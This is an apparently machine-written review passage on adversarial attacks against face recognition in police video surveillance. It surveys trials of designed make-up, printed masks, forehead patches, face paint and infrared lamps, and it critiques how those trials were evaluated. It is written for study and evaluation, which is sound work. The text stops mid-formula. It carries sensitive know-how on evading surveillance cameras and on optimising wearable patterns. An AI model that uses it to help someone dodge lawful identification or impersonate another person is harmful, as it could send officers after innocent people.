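# Adversarial robustness of face recognition in video surveillance: attacks, defences and gaps in evaluation

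## How video surveillance recognises faces, and who might attack it

Face recognition software in video surveillance finds faces in camera footage and compares them with pictures of particular people. Police forces run it on live video from streets and stations, and investigators run it on recordings after a crime. The software relies on neural networks, and in 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make such a network give a wrong answer. In an adversarial attack, someone alters a face, a scene or an image to make a model give a wrong result. The adversarial robustness of a surveillance system is its ability to keep recognising the right people, and nobody else, under such attacks.

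Most of the research concerns attacks with one of two aims. Evasion, which some authors call dodging, stops the system from matching a person to their own enrolled image. Impersonation makes it match them to somebody else. Following a single face through the system shows where either attack could work.

### One passer-by, from camera to officer

The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how London's Metropolitan Police use face recognition. Cameras, usually movable, film people in a public place. Software converts each face into numbers and compares them with those of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score reaches a preset level, officers examine the two images and decide what to do.

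Suppose a woman wanted by the police walks past a surveillance camera. Her photograph is on the watchlist, the set of enrolled faces against which the system compares passers-by. The camera records her as a series of still frames, losing some detail in the process. Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017), in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point to motion blur, low resolution and the compression used to transmit and store video.

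Next, face detection software marks the position of each face in each frame. The number of faces detected can vary widely between algorithms. When Grother and colleagues ran different algorithms on the same 20 hours or so of video from a transport terminus, the counts ranged from 8 to 150 faces a minute, while the more accurate algorithms found 10 to 15. If the detector finds no face in a frame, the later stages have no face to process.

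The software then links the woman's face from frame to frame into a track, the sequence of face images it attributes to one person moving through the camera's view. If somebody steps in front of her, the track can split into two or three, and the system runs a separate search for each.

The software then aligns the face by locating points such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and turning and scaling the face into a standard position. Alignment can improve accuracy even on good photographs. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite a rise from 98.87% to 99.63% in the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, when its developers added alignment.

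The recognition model turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Developers train the model so that embeddings of one person lie close together and embeddings of different people lie apart. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For embeddings $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides this sum by the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors, so only their directions matter. The result lies between −1 and 1, and the system compares it with a threshold.

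In a made-up example with embeddings of just three numbers, the woman's watchlist photograph gives (2, 1, 2) and a clear frame of her face gives (2, 2, 1). Each has length 3, and the products of their corresponding numbers add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.80, she matches. If something alters her appearance so that the frame gives (2, −1, 2), also of length 3, the products add up to 4 − 1 + 4 = 7 and the similarity drops to 7/9, about 0.78. She no longer matches, although the two embeddings are still fairly close.

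An evader needs only that small drop, but the altered face can match someone else on the watchlist. If another person's entry has the embedding (1, −2, 2), the woman's altered face scores 8/9 against it, up from 0 for the clear frame, so the system matches her to that person instead of to her own entry.

When a score exceeds the threshold, the application sends a notification. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, calls this an alert in its *Terminology*. An engagement officer then judges whether the match is right and whether to approach the person. According to Holgate and Farbey, the Metropolitan Police's system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match and blurs their face on the officers' screens.

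The human check is a useful but imperfect safeguard. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge station stopped Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants in the High Court case, after the system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Although they doubted the match, the officers questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Nobody had attacked the system, but the case suggests that a false match can have consequences for the person matched even when officers suspect an error.

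### Why a street camera differs from a phone or a border gate

A phone that unlocks by face compares its holder with one enrolled person. Kilany and Mahfouz call this verification, and they call comparing one face with many identification. A passport gate also performs verification, because the traveller claims to be one particular person. Phone owners and travellers want the match to succeed, so they stand close, look at the camera and hold still. If the match fails, the phone owner tries again. At the passport gates Grother and colleagues describe, an immigration officer watches a row of five and can open one by hand or send the traveller to an ordinary desk.

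People in the street make no claim about who they are. In MeriTalk's *NIST's FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology*, Patrick Grother of NIST distinguishes cooperative subjects, who knowingly face the camera, from non-cooperative ones, whose faces may be turned away or partly hidden, and uncooperative ones, who cover their faces with sunglasses and caps. He rates the uncooperative group as the hardest to identify. Most passers-by are unintentionally non-cooperative. Someone trying to evade recognition is uncooperative, and also benefits from the ordinary difficulties of surveillance footage, such as distance and blur. If the match threshold is 0.80, an attack needs to lower the similarity score much less for a distant, blurred face at 0.85 than for a sharp one at 0.95.

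Unlike a phone, which has a single enrolled owner, a surveillance system compares each face with many enrolled people, so it has more chances to raise a false alert. For surveillance of a transport terminus, Grother and colleagues assume between a hundred and ten thousand enrolled people and about ten thousand passers-by per camera each day. At the upper end, that makes 100 million comparisons a day. If one comparison in a million went wrong, the camera would produce about 100 false alerts daily, nearly all of them about people who were never on the list. Operators therefore set a high threshold for a match, which means an evader can avoid detection with a smaller reduction in their similarity score.

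The College of Policing defines a missed alert as the case where a person on the watchlist passes through the zone of recognition and no alert follows. A phone owner notices a failed match immediately and can try again. On the street, an evader who triggers no alert looks like any other passer-by, so nobody asks them for a second try. However, a walk past a camera supplies many frames, and the evader must keep the match score down in enough of them to defeat whatever rule the system uses to combine them.

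### Aims, knowledge and access

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can access. The usual terms for an attacker's knowledge come from general research on neural networks. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, define a white-box attacker as one who has the model's full structure and parameters, and a black-box attacker as one who has no access to its internals. Their grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the structure without the parameters.

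Many black-box methods send the model a series of images and read its outputs. A street camera does not show its scores to the person in front of it, who can at best see whether an officer approaches. A transfer attack is therefore more realistic. The attacker builds it on a model they have and relies on it also working against the different model behind the camera. An attacker may also know that the system has a particular defence and design an attack against it, which is called an adaptive attack.

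Attackers may also need to know where the cameras are. Grother and colleagues observe that keeping one's head down or wearing glasses, hats and masks can be completely effective at avoiding recognition, but that it depends on this knowledge. Without it, a person would have to do these things all the time.

The table sets out the main combinations. Its ratings of plausibility are judgements from how the systems work; they are not measured frequencies.

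| Aim and access | Knowledge | Tries | Need to look ordinary | Live cameras | Later search of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion through own appearance | Where the camera is; a substitute model helps | One walk past, with no score returned | High if officers stand nearby | Plausible | Plausible, but the evader must act before filming and cannot adjust afterwards |
| Evasion through the scene, such as its lighting | Camera position and local conditions | Several, if nobody watches the site | Moderate: staff may notice the change | Plausible at an unattended site | Plausible, again only before filming |
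| Impersonation through own appearance | Pictures of the other person, and whether that person is on the list | One walk past | High: an officer compares both images | Less plausible | Plausible as a way to mislead an investigation, though reviewers also compare faces |
| Flooding operators with false alerts | Who is likely to be on the list | Many walks or many people | Low for faces, higher for the group | Conceivable | Weak: reviewers have more time |
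| Evasion or impersonation through the video stream | Ranges from black-box to white-box, plus a way into the network or files | Few in live video, many on a stored copy | The altered pixels must escape notice | Needs an intruder or insider working at video speed | Plausible for anyone who handles the file |
| Any of the three aims through watchlist images | How the operator collects and enrols pictures | Few | The picture must pass as a normal portrait | Limited to people who supply or handle pictures | Similar, with more time where a database is permanent |

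Flooding a system with false alerts targets the officers who review them as much as the software. The College of Policing advises that false alerts should in most scenarios stay at or below 0.1% of the people who pass, or up to ten for a crowd of ten thousand. Officers have to look at every additional one. Grother and colleagues recommend adjusting the system so that the number of alerts fits the staff available. During a flood, the natural adjustment is to raise the threshold, which would make evasion easier for anyone else on the watchlist. This is an inference from the design, and a trial with working officers would be needed to find out how they respond.

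Access to watchlist images depends heavily on local practice. In an article on the Metropolitan Police's plan for fixed cameras in London's West End, Computer Weekly reports that the force draws up its watchlist less than 24 hours before a deployment and deletes it immediately afterwards. This leaves an outsider little time to tamper with the list, but doesn't protect against a bad photograph already in the collection from which officers draw it.

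### Why changing pixels requires access to the stream

Much of the laboratory work concerns digital attacks, which alter the image file or video stream after capture. For evasion, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to a captured image $x$ that pulls its embedding away from the enrolled one:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,w\big)$$

Here $f$ is the recognition model, $w$ is the embedding on the watchlist, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change so that a person doesn't notice it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a model correctly classifies a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassifies it after each pixel is shifted by at most 4 steps out of 255.

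A passer-by cannot add $\delta$ to $x$, because $x$ is the captured image and its pixel values do not exist until the sensor has recorded the light coming through the lens. To add $\delta$, an attacker has to change the data between the sensor and the recognition model, whether in the camera's software, on the network or in a stored file. In live video, the attacker would also have to alter each frame as it arrives.

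A person in the street can attack face recognition only by changing their face, what they wear or the lighting before capture, and the effect must survive everything that happens afterwards. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) lists lens distortion, sensor noise, the camera's colour processing and video compression among the obstacles. Faint pixel patterns tend to disappear in this process. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) explains that designers of physical attacks therefore use visible patterns, optimised over many simulated changes in brightness, blur, size and angle. It also describes a 2016 experiment in which Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled an object classifier. However, a flat print in front of a phone is a much easier case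 than a face that turns, moves and passes several cameras with different settings.

### Live alerts and later searches

A low score can keep a live system from raising an alert, but an investigator who searches the recordings later may still find the person. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) gives an example in which software splits one woman's appearance into three tracks. On the developer's own scale, where the threshold is 4.0, she scores 1.626 and 2.798 in the first two tracks and 4.498 in the third, where the system identifies her. Without the third track, a live system would produce no alert, but an investigator reading the ranked lists from the other two would still find her in third place on one and second on the other.

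Investigators can read such lists because they search a short clip and have hours to do it. In the test by Grother and colleagues, with 48,000 people enrolled, the most accurate algorithm missed 35% of the people it should have found when the threshold allowed only ten false positives, and 26% when reviewers took the top-ranked candidate regardless of score. Hom and colleagues report that by 2024 the best algorithm missed only 5% under the ten-false-positive condition. Recognition of people who are not trying to hide has therefore improved greatly, but neither edition of the test covers evasion, so it is unclear how much of the improvement carries over to people who are trying to hide.

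A person can evade a live camera with a match score just below the threshold, but evading a later search requires a score low enough to keep them out of the candidates a reviewer will examine. Because recordings last, an investigator can also search them again with a newer model, when someone who dressed to defeat the old one can no longer change what they wore. Recordings also give a digital attacker more time than live video does, particularly where footage passes through a shop or another private owner before it reaches the police.

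A published attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt. Suppose a woman is using an attack to avoid recognition. The detector finds her face in 40 frames and the system recognises her in 4 of them. Her frame recognition rate, the share of frames with a detected face in which the system correctly recognises the person, is 10%. The attack succeeded in 36 of the 40 frames, but if results are counted by person and one recognised frame is enough for an alert, it failed.

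Presentation attack detection is a defence that checks for masks, printed photographs, screens or disguises that somebody shows to the camera. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. The proof does not cover attacks outside that limit.

### Evading the police or protecting privacy

Some researchers treat evading face recognition as an attack, while others treat it as privacy protection. Nguyen and colleagues regard adversaries who wear patterned shirts, glasses or hats to avoid recognition as a severe threat to the security and safety of surveillance. Wei and colleagues describe adversarial eyewear, make-up and projected light as privacy protections that conceal identity before a camera can record it. Kilany and Mahfouz cite the eyeglass frames that Mahmood Sharif and colleagues introduced in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) as an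 example of a white-box attack, while Wei and colleagues cite the same frames as a founding example of physical de-identification.

The disagreement follows a wider one about the cameras. According to Holgate and Farbey, police forces see live recognition as a powerful tool for preventing and detecting crime and finding missing persons. The claimants objected that it takes biometric data from large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge, and that the overwhelming majority of them are not suspected of anything. Glasses that lower a similarity score do so for both a wanted man and a protester, and measuring this effect does not settle whether the wearer was justified.

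The two descriptions differ in what counts as success. A person evading arrest may accept any result that hides their own name. For de-identification, Wei and colleagues also require that the altered face match nobody else and that a human observer should fail to recognise the person. The woman with the embedding (2, −1, 2) would evade recognition successfully but would not meet this privacy standard, because her alteration sends officers after somebody else on the watchlist.

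### What the existing surveys cover

Few of the many reviews of the field deal with faces in surveillance video. Nguyen and colleagues come closest. They cover physical attacks on the detection, identification, tracking and action recognition of people, and discuss the difficulty of facing several cameras at once. However, their framework treats identification as a single-frame task and uses video only for tracking and action recognition, so it has no category for recognising a face across a whole track.

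The survey by Kilany and Mahfouz, published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, concerns verification, the one-to-one comparison used to unlock a phone or check a passport. Five of the eleven defences in its summary table were tested only on general image collections, such as handwritten digits and everyday objects. Another review, *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition*, deals with smartphones. Guo and colleagues cover computer vision as a whole and treat biometric systems as one application.

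Wei and colleagues examine 112 de-identification methods and compare their coverage with that of thirteen earlier surveys. By their count, only one of the thirteen included physical methods, and none analysed how researchers evaluate the results. Their formal definition of de-identification starts from a single face image or video frame.

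## Masks, patches and make-up tested on people in front of cameras

Researchers have tried to defeat face recognition with patterned glasses, printed masks, forehead patches, make-up and face paint, and in several trials filmed or photographed volunteers wearing them. In one corridor test, carefully designed make-up cut the share of frames in which the system recognised people from nearly half to about one in eighty. But anything worn on a face also hides part of it, so some of the effect may come from the covering rather than the pattern.

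### How a worn pattern lowers the score

An embedding depends on the whole face, so changing one part of the face can change the embedding. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the gradient, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the similarity score. Software adjusts the pattern slightly to lower the score, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the score stops falling.

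Researchers still dispute why this works so well. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that neural networks behave almost linearly, so the effects of many small changes add up. In a simple example, a classifier gives an image a 12% probability of belonging to a certain class, and shifting every input value by 0.5 in the right direction raises this to 82%.

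A worn object can change only a few of the pixels in a face image, but it can change them a great deal. Suppose, as a simplification, that each pixel contributes separately to the score, and that an evader needs to lower the score by 0.2. In a face image of 50,000 pixels, a digital attack could do this by lowering each pixel's contribution by 0.000004. A pattern covering 6.5% of the image would need changes about fifteen times as large. These changes would be easy to see, but that matters less if they look like decoration.

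### Allowing for movement, distance and light

A pattern optimised on a single photograph may stop working when the wearer turns their head. Anish Athalye and colleagues proposed what became the usual remedy in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, optimises the pattern for its average effect over many simulated conditions. Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, applied the idea to a printed face mask. Leaving out a term that keeps the colours smooth, they solve

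$$\min_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\theta}\Big[\cos\big(f(R_\theta(M,x)),\,w_x\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the pattern, $x$ is a photograph of a face, and $\theta$ is a random choice of conditions, such as a slightly crooked mask in dim light. $R_\theta$ draws the mask on the face under those conditions, $f$ is the recognition model, and $w_x$ is the enrolled embedding of the person in the photograph. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and conditions.

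In a made-up system with a threshold of 0.80, pattern A gives a similarity of 0.20 from the front, 0.85 with the head turned and 0.90 in dim light, an average of 0.65. Pattern B gives 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, an average of 0.60. An attacker who optimised only for the frontal photograph would choose A, and the system would recognise them as soon as they turned their head. Optimising for the average favours B, which stays below the threshold in all three conditions. However, a low average can still include a condition in which the pattern fails, and the simulation covers only the conditions that its programmers thought of.

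### The eyeglass frames of 2016

In the best-known early attack of this kind, *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). Sharif and colleagues adjusted the colours step by step over several pictures of the wearer so that the pattern would still work despite slight natural movements. They designed some frames to evade recognition and others to impersonate another person.

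The eyeglass frames showed that a small, wearable area could be enough to fool face recognition, but under easy conditions for the attacker. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* points out that the photographs were portraits taken head-on from a single viewpoint. Later researchers designed eyeglass frames with generative networks and tested them on video. In their impersonation tests, as summarised in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026), the system matched the wearer to the intended person in an average of 67.58% of video frames.

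### Four trials on volunteers

Four later trials tested other worn patterns on 10 to 30 people each. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, recruited ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28. Software used one recognition model to find the areas of each participant's face that most influenced the model's decision. The researchers added natural-looking make-up to those areas in a photograph, repeating the process until the model no longer recognised the person. A make-up artist then copied the design onto the real face.

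Each of the twenty participants walked along a corridor past two cameras three times. The system recognised them in 47.57% of the frames with a detected face when they wore no make-up, in 33.73% with random make-up, and in 1.22% with the designed make-up. It never recognised twelve of the participants in the designed make-up, and the highest rate among the other eight was 5.22%. That rate and the separate figures for the two cameras are consistent with six recognised frames out of 115, one short of the seven that the system required for an alert.

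Zolfi and colleagues optimised a single mask pattern for all wearers, using 500 photographs of 100 people who did not take part in the trial. Fifteen men and fifteen women then walked along a corridor past one camera. Each did so seven times: once with a bare face, four times in comparison masks, and twice in the optimised pattern, printed once on fabric and once on paper. The system counted a person as identified if it recognised them in seven frames out of ten. It identified only one of the 30 people in the fabric mask, which the paper gives as 3.34%. In every comparison mask, it identified at least 25.

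Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, put a printed patch on the foreheads of ten people. Their method uses a model's similarity scores and needs no gradient. Software adds random shapes to a blank patch, keeps the shape that lowers the score most, and repeats this over thousands of queries. In 60-second videos, the participants walked towards a camera and moved their heads naturally within a range of 15 degrees.

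Only the trial in *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) used photographs instead of video. The researchers painted patterns on 20 people and took 1,120 pictures of them with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. They measured how accurately ten recognition models matched pictures of the same person.

| Trial | People and material | Model attacked | Attacker's knowledge | Comparison | Result |
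|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guetta and colleagues: make-up | 20 people, video from two corridor cameras | ArcFace | Black-box; designed on FaceNet | Random make-up, no make-up | Recognised in 1.22% of frames, against 33.73% and 47.57% |
| Zolfi and colleagues: fabric mask | 30 people, video from one corridor camera | ArcFace | White-box | Four other masks, no mask | 3.34% of people identified, against at least 83.34% with other masks |
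| Kaznacheev and colleagues: forehead patch | 10 people, 60-second videos | ArcFace and FaceNet | Similarity scores from ArcFace, nothing from FaceNet | None in the video test | Misidentified in 63–72% of frames on ArcFace, 92–99% on FaceNet |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues: face paint | 20 people, 1,120 photographs | Ten models | White-box for one model, black-box for nine (most effective pattern) | Random paint, no paint | Average accuracy 80.2%, against 94.9% and 99.5% |

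The four attacks can't be ranked from the results column, because it mixes frames, people and comparisons between photographs. The mask trial shows how much the unit matters. When participants wore masks printed with the lower half of another person's face, the system recognised them in only about 30% of frames, yet it still identified at least 25 of the 30 participants.

Of the four, only Zolfi and colleagues optimised their pattern over simulated changes of position and light. Guetta and colleagues designed the make-up on a frontal photograph, and Kaznacheev and colleagues placed their patch at a fixed position on aligned pictures. Both designs still had an effect when people moved, possibly because make-up and large printed shapes are coarse, so blur and compression damage them less than they damage fine pixel patterns, but none of the trials tested this explanation.

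### What the attackers knew about the model

The live mask test was white-box, because Zolfi and colleagues optimised the mask on the same 100-layer ArcFace model that they used with the corridor camera. Their figure of 3.34% therefore applies to an attacker who has a copy of the target model, which few people walking past a police camera would have.

The researchers also tested the recorded faces on other models and reported a similar effect. This is useful evidence that the attack transfers, but all nine models belong to one design family, ResNet. In tests on edited photographs, the mask lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1 on the model used to design it. The averages on ArcFace models with 50, 34 and 18 layers were 0.168, 0.182 and 0.282. The attack was weakest on the 18-layer model, which is the least similar to the one used to design the mask, although all three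 averages would still be below the live system's threshold of 0.38.

Guetta and colleagues describe a black-box attack in which they used FaceNet to design the make-up and ArcFace as the target. However, one passage of their paper names ArcFace as the design model, which would make the trial white-box. This is probably a slip, because the same passage gives the design model's input size as 160 by 160 pixels, whereas the target's was 112 by 112.

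Kaznacheev and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box, but the attacker submits thousands of images and receives a similarity score for each. Someone trying to evade a surveillance camera gets no such scores, so the results on FaceNet, which was not used in the design, are closer to real conditions.

Those results are surprisingly high because attacks usually work less well on models other than the one used to design them. This attack caused FaceNet to misidentify the wearer more often than ArcFace, whose scores had guided the design. FaceNet may be more prone to error, and the comparisons with ordinary coverings support this.

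### How much comes from covering the face

A patch or mask can lower the score in three ways. It hides part of the wearer's face, it may add features that resemble someone else's, and its pattern may exploit a weakness of the model. The table below separates these effects as far as the trials allow. For Kaznacheev and colleagues, the comparison comes from tests on edited photographs, because they report none for their videos.

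| Measure | Bare face | Ordinary or random covering | Part of another face | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up: frames recognised | 47.57% | 33.73% | not tested | 1.22% |
| Mask: frames recognised | 74.83% | 53.04–54.76% | 28.36–30.85% | 5.72% (fabric) |
| Forehead patch on ArcFace: attack success per image pair | not reported | 2.3% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
| Forehead patch on FaceNet: attack success per image pair | not reported | 15.9% | 68.2% | 86.4% |
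| Face paint: average accuracy | 99.5% | 94.9% | not tested | 80.2% |

The make-up trial gives fairly clear evidence that the design matters. Random make-up lowered recognition by about 14 percentage points, and the designed make-up lowered it by a further 33. The designed make-up was no heavier, averaging 2.64 on a measure of colour intensity in the edited photographs, against 2.85 for the random make-up. Results varied widely between people, though. For one woman, random make-up alone reduced recognition from 34.74% to 4.39% of frames, and neither camera raised an alert.

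Covering the lower face with a plain blue mask lowered the system's score by about 22 points. Printing another person's lower face on the mask lowered it by roughly another 23, and using the optimised pattern instead lowered it by about 24 more. The optimised masks resembled the lower half of a man's face, even one that Zolfi and colleagues designed using only photographs of women. Much of the effect may therefore come from presenting the model with a different face, which requires no knowledge of the model.

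The result for ordinary masks also depends on how the operator enrols people. Zolfi and colleagues added digitally masked versions of each participant's pictures to the enrolled data, which made masked faces easier to recognise. In a separate test on photographs of 100 people, the average similarity for a face in a blue mask was 0.547 with this kind of enrolment and 0.399 without it. The lower average is only just above the trial's threshold of 0.38, so a plain mask might be much better at preventing recognition against a watchlist of ordinary portraits than it was in the corridor.

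Optimising the forehead patch made much more difference on ArcFace than on FaceNet. A plain rectangle or another person's forehead hardly affected ArcFace, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of the 80.7% success rate on edited photographs. On FaceNet, another person's forehead succeeded in 68.2% of cases, and the optimised patch added only 18 percentage points.

Kaznacheev and colleagues did not report a video test with a bare forehead or a plain patch, which is a serious gap. In the two corridor trials, ArcFace models failed to recognise people in 25% and 52% of frames even with nothing on their faces. Such failures could account for some of the 63 to 72% on ArcFace, and covering the forehead could account for much of the 92 to 99% on FaceNet.

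The paper is also inconsistent about where the filming took place. The results include separate figures for outdoor daylight, but the limitations section describes the test as indoor and lists outdoor lighting among the conditions still to be tested. Until the researchers resolve this, the outdoor figures deserve little weight.

### Simulated paint and real faces

The face-paint study is useful because it tested the same patterns in simulation and on people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues laid each pattern over photographs, then used ChatGPT's image generator to produce more realistic pictures of painted faces. With the most effective pattern, the average accuracy of the ten models was 29.2% on the overlays and 26.2% on the generated pictures, but 80.2% on real painted faces.

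The patterns ranked in the same order in simulation as on real faces. A second optimised pattern, restricted to a limited range of colours, was less effective than the first in the generated pictures, with an average accuracy of 69.3%, and slightly less effective on real faces, at 82.8%. But the difference between the two patterns was 43 points in simulation and less than three on real faces. Simulation can help researchers choose a pattern, but it is a poor guide to how well that pattern will work when painted on a face.

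Some of the gap may come from the photographs rather than the paint. The real pictures were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers set each model's threshold using unpainted pictures from the same sessions, all of which makes recognition easier. The paint moved similarity scores towards the threshold, but often not below it. The same paint might succeed more often on blurred street footage, where scores start lower. Several participants also reported that they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a stricter threshold, but the reports are anecdotal and the paper doesn't count them.

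They conclude that the patterns work well against convolutional networks, which analyse small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine the results, and less well against transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. The results on the generated pictures support this. With the most effective pattern, the three transformers were 44 to 50% accurate, and the seven convolutional networks were 4 to 37% accurate.

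On real faces, the division is much less clear. The transformers scored 91 to 94%, but two convolutional networks did better, at 95.0% and 97.2%. The two versions of FaceNet fell to 55.3% and 48.7%. The forehead patch also had its highest figures against FaceNet, which seems to be an unusually easy target, and results against it are weak evidence about newer systems. The network that scored 95.0% has 100 layers and a similar design to the ArcFace models that failed in both corridors. The trials differed in both attack and image quality, so they can't show which caused the difference in results.

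An evader also has to avoid attracting people's attention. Kaznacheev and colleagues accept that human observers would probably notice their forehead patch. Zolfi and colleagues argue that a printed mask would not attract attention during the COVID-19 pandemic, though this depends on how many other people are wearing masks. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually be simpler than using their paint and give stronger anonymity.

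### Commercial systems and the trials of 2026

These four trials used models that researchers can download, and commercial products may behave differently. Wei and colleagues describe transferring worn attacks to unknown commercial systems without querying them as a central challenge. They report one notable success, in which 3D-printed shapes worn on the face evaded four commercial services for presentation attack detection, two mobile systems and two access control systems.

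Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked a commercial face recognition camera of the kind that controls access to buildings. Five volunteers each covered part of their face with a phone displaying an adversarial patch. With two versions of the researchers' method, the camera failed to recognise the right person in 48% and 56% of attempts. Each figure is based on 125 attempts, all by the same five people.

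The volunteers also displayed patches made with the method of Zolfi and colleagues, and these succeeded in 28% of attempts. This is far below the 29 out of 30 people who evaded the corridor system, but this time the attack was black-box, the pattern appeared on a phone instead of a mask, and each attempt counted separately. For comparison, Leonenkova and colleagues note that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, though they give no rates.

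The new patches were less effective on Face++, a commercial online service, where they gave average similarities of 0.755 and 0.777, only slightly below the 0.784 to 0.804 of older methods. The study gives no score for the uncovered faces, so we cannot tell how much any of the patches lowered the similarity. Neither this study nor the earlier tests on phones and access control covers a commercial watchlist system that films people as they walk past.

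Two other physical studies from 2026 used faces on a laptop screen instead of live participants. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), a phone camera filmed photographs of 50 people while the researchers interfered with the camera electronically. *Ghost Attack* (2026) tested an optical illusion. Both papers give ease of repetition as a reason for using a screen, and *Ghost Attack* concludes that tests with people would not change its main findings. That may be true of attacks on the camera or the light in front of it, which leave the face unchanged. For patterns that people wear, a test on a screen can't replace one on people, because the face-paint study found a difference of about 50 percentage points between simulated and real faces.

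## Attacks on lighting, the face detector and the tracker

Before a surveillance system can compare a face with a watchlist, it has to find the face, align it and follow it from frame to frame. If one of these steps fails, the recognition model may receive no face, a distorted one, or the faces of two people mixed together. Researchers have interfered with these steps using infrared light, flickering lamps and projectors. In recorded driving footage, they have misled a tracker by changing only two or three frames. But the tests on faces mostly used phones and webcams, and the tracker test involved only vehicles.

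### What happens when an early stage fails

The table follows each failure through to the operator's screen. The last column is an inference from how these systems work.

| Failure | What the recognition model receives | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| No face detected | Nothing | No alert, as if the person were not on the watchlist |
| Face badly aligned | A shifted, tilted or wrongly scaled face | Usually no alert, occasionally one naming the wrong person |
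| Track broken | The right faces, divided among several short tracks | No alert if every piece falls short, or several alerts for one person |
| Track joined to another person's | Faces of two people in one track | No alert, or an alert that points to the wrong passer-by |

Missed detections can also distort published results. The frame recognition rate counts only frames with a detected face. Suppose a camera films a woman in 100 frames, an attack prevents detection in 90 of them, and the system recognises her in 9 of the other 10. Her frame recognition rate is 90%, so the attack appears to have failed, although the system recognised her in only 9 of the 100 frames. A study of such an attack needs to report how often the detector found a face.

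Poor alignment is harder to notice, because the system still produces an embedding and a score. If a shadow or a bright spot shifts the points the software identifies as the eyes and mouth, the software crops and rotates the face incorrectly. The recognition model then compares a distorted face with the watchlist, and the low score looks like any other non-match.

### Infrared light on the face

Many camera sensors respond to infrared light that people cannot see, and record it as pale purple. In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) used this to hide a face from face recognition software. A volunteer wore a cap with small infrared lamps that lit his face. The landmark detector could not find a valid set of facial points, so the system had no face to crop.

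The researchers filmed the volunteer for five seconds while he turned his head as far as he could, and the detector found no face in any frame. They report this as a 100% success rate for evasion, but it comes from one clip of one person. At 25 frames per second the clip would contain 125 frames, but these are not independent tests because they all show the same face under the same lamps. The paper reports no comparison clip with the lamps off. A sharply turned head can defeat a detector without any attack, though this would not explain failures in the frames where he faced the camera. The light probably worked, but the clip does not show how often it would work on other people or at other distances.

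Zhou and colleagues kept the sample small for medical reasons, since they estimated that the lamps lit the skin about 50% more strongly than sunlight does. They also limited each exposure to one minute, with five minutes' rest. They expected that an evader would need stronger lamps outdoors.

Impersonation with infrared light was harder. The volunteer had up to ten minutes to adjust the lamps for each target, while software showed him how closely his face matched the target's. A street camera would not give an attacker this feedback. In simulations on photographs, the researchers found a suitable light pattern for 73 to 76% of the targets who looked most like the attacker, but for 14 to 19% of the least similar group they tested.

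Researchers disagree about whether an infrared filter would stop the attack. Fang, Jiang and colleagues write in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) that such filters easily remove the light. Zhou and colleagues reject a filter on the lens because surveillance cameras need infrared light at night. Both could be right, since a camera that used the filter only in daylight would remain vulnerable after dark. Neither team tested a filter against the attack.

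Zhou and colleagues also propose checking images for infrared spots before recognition, and point out that their calibration tool can already find them. But the tool needs two photographs of the same person, one with the lamps on and one with them off. A surveillance camera would rarely have the lamps-off photograph, and the researchers did not test the tool as a defence.

### Lamps that flicker too fast to see

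Many digital cameras use a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. If a lamp switches on and off very quickly, some rows collect more light than others, and the picture has dark stripes that nobody in the room can see. Fang and colleagues describe the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ as

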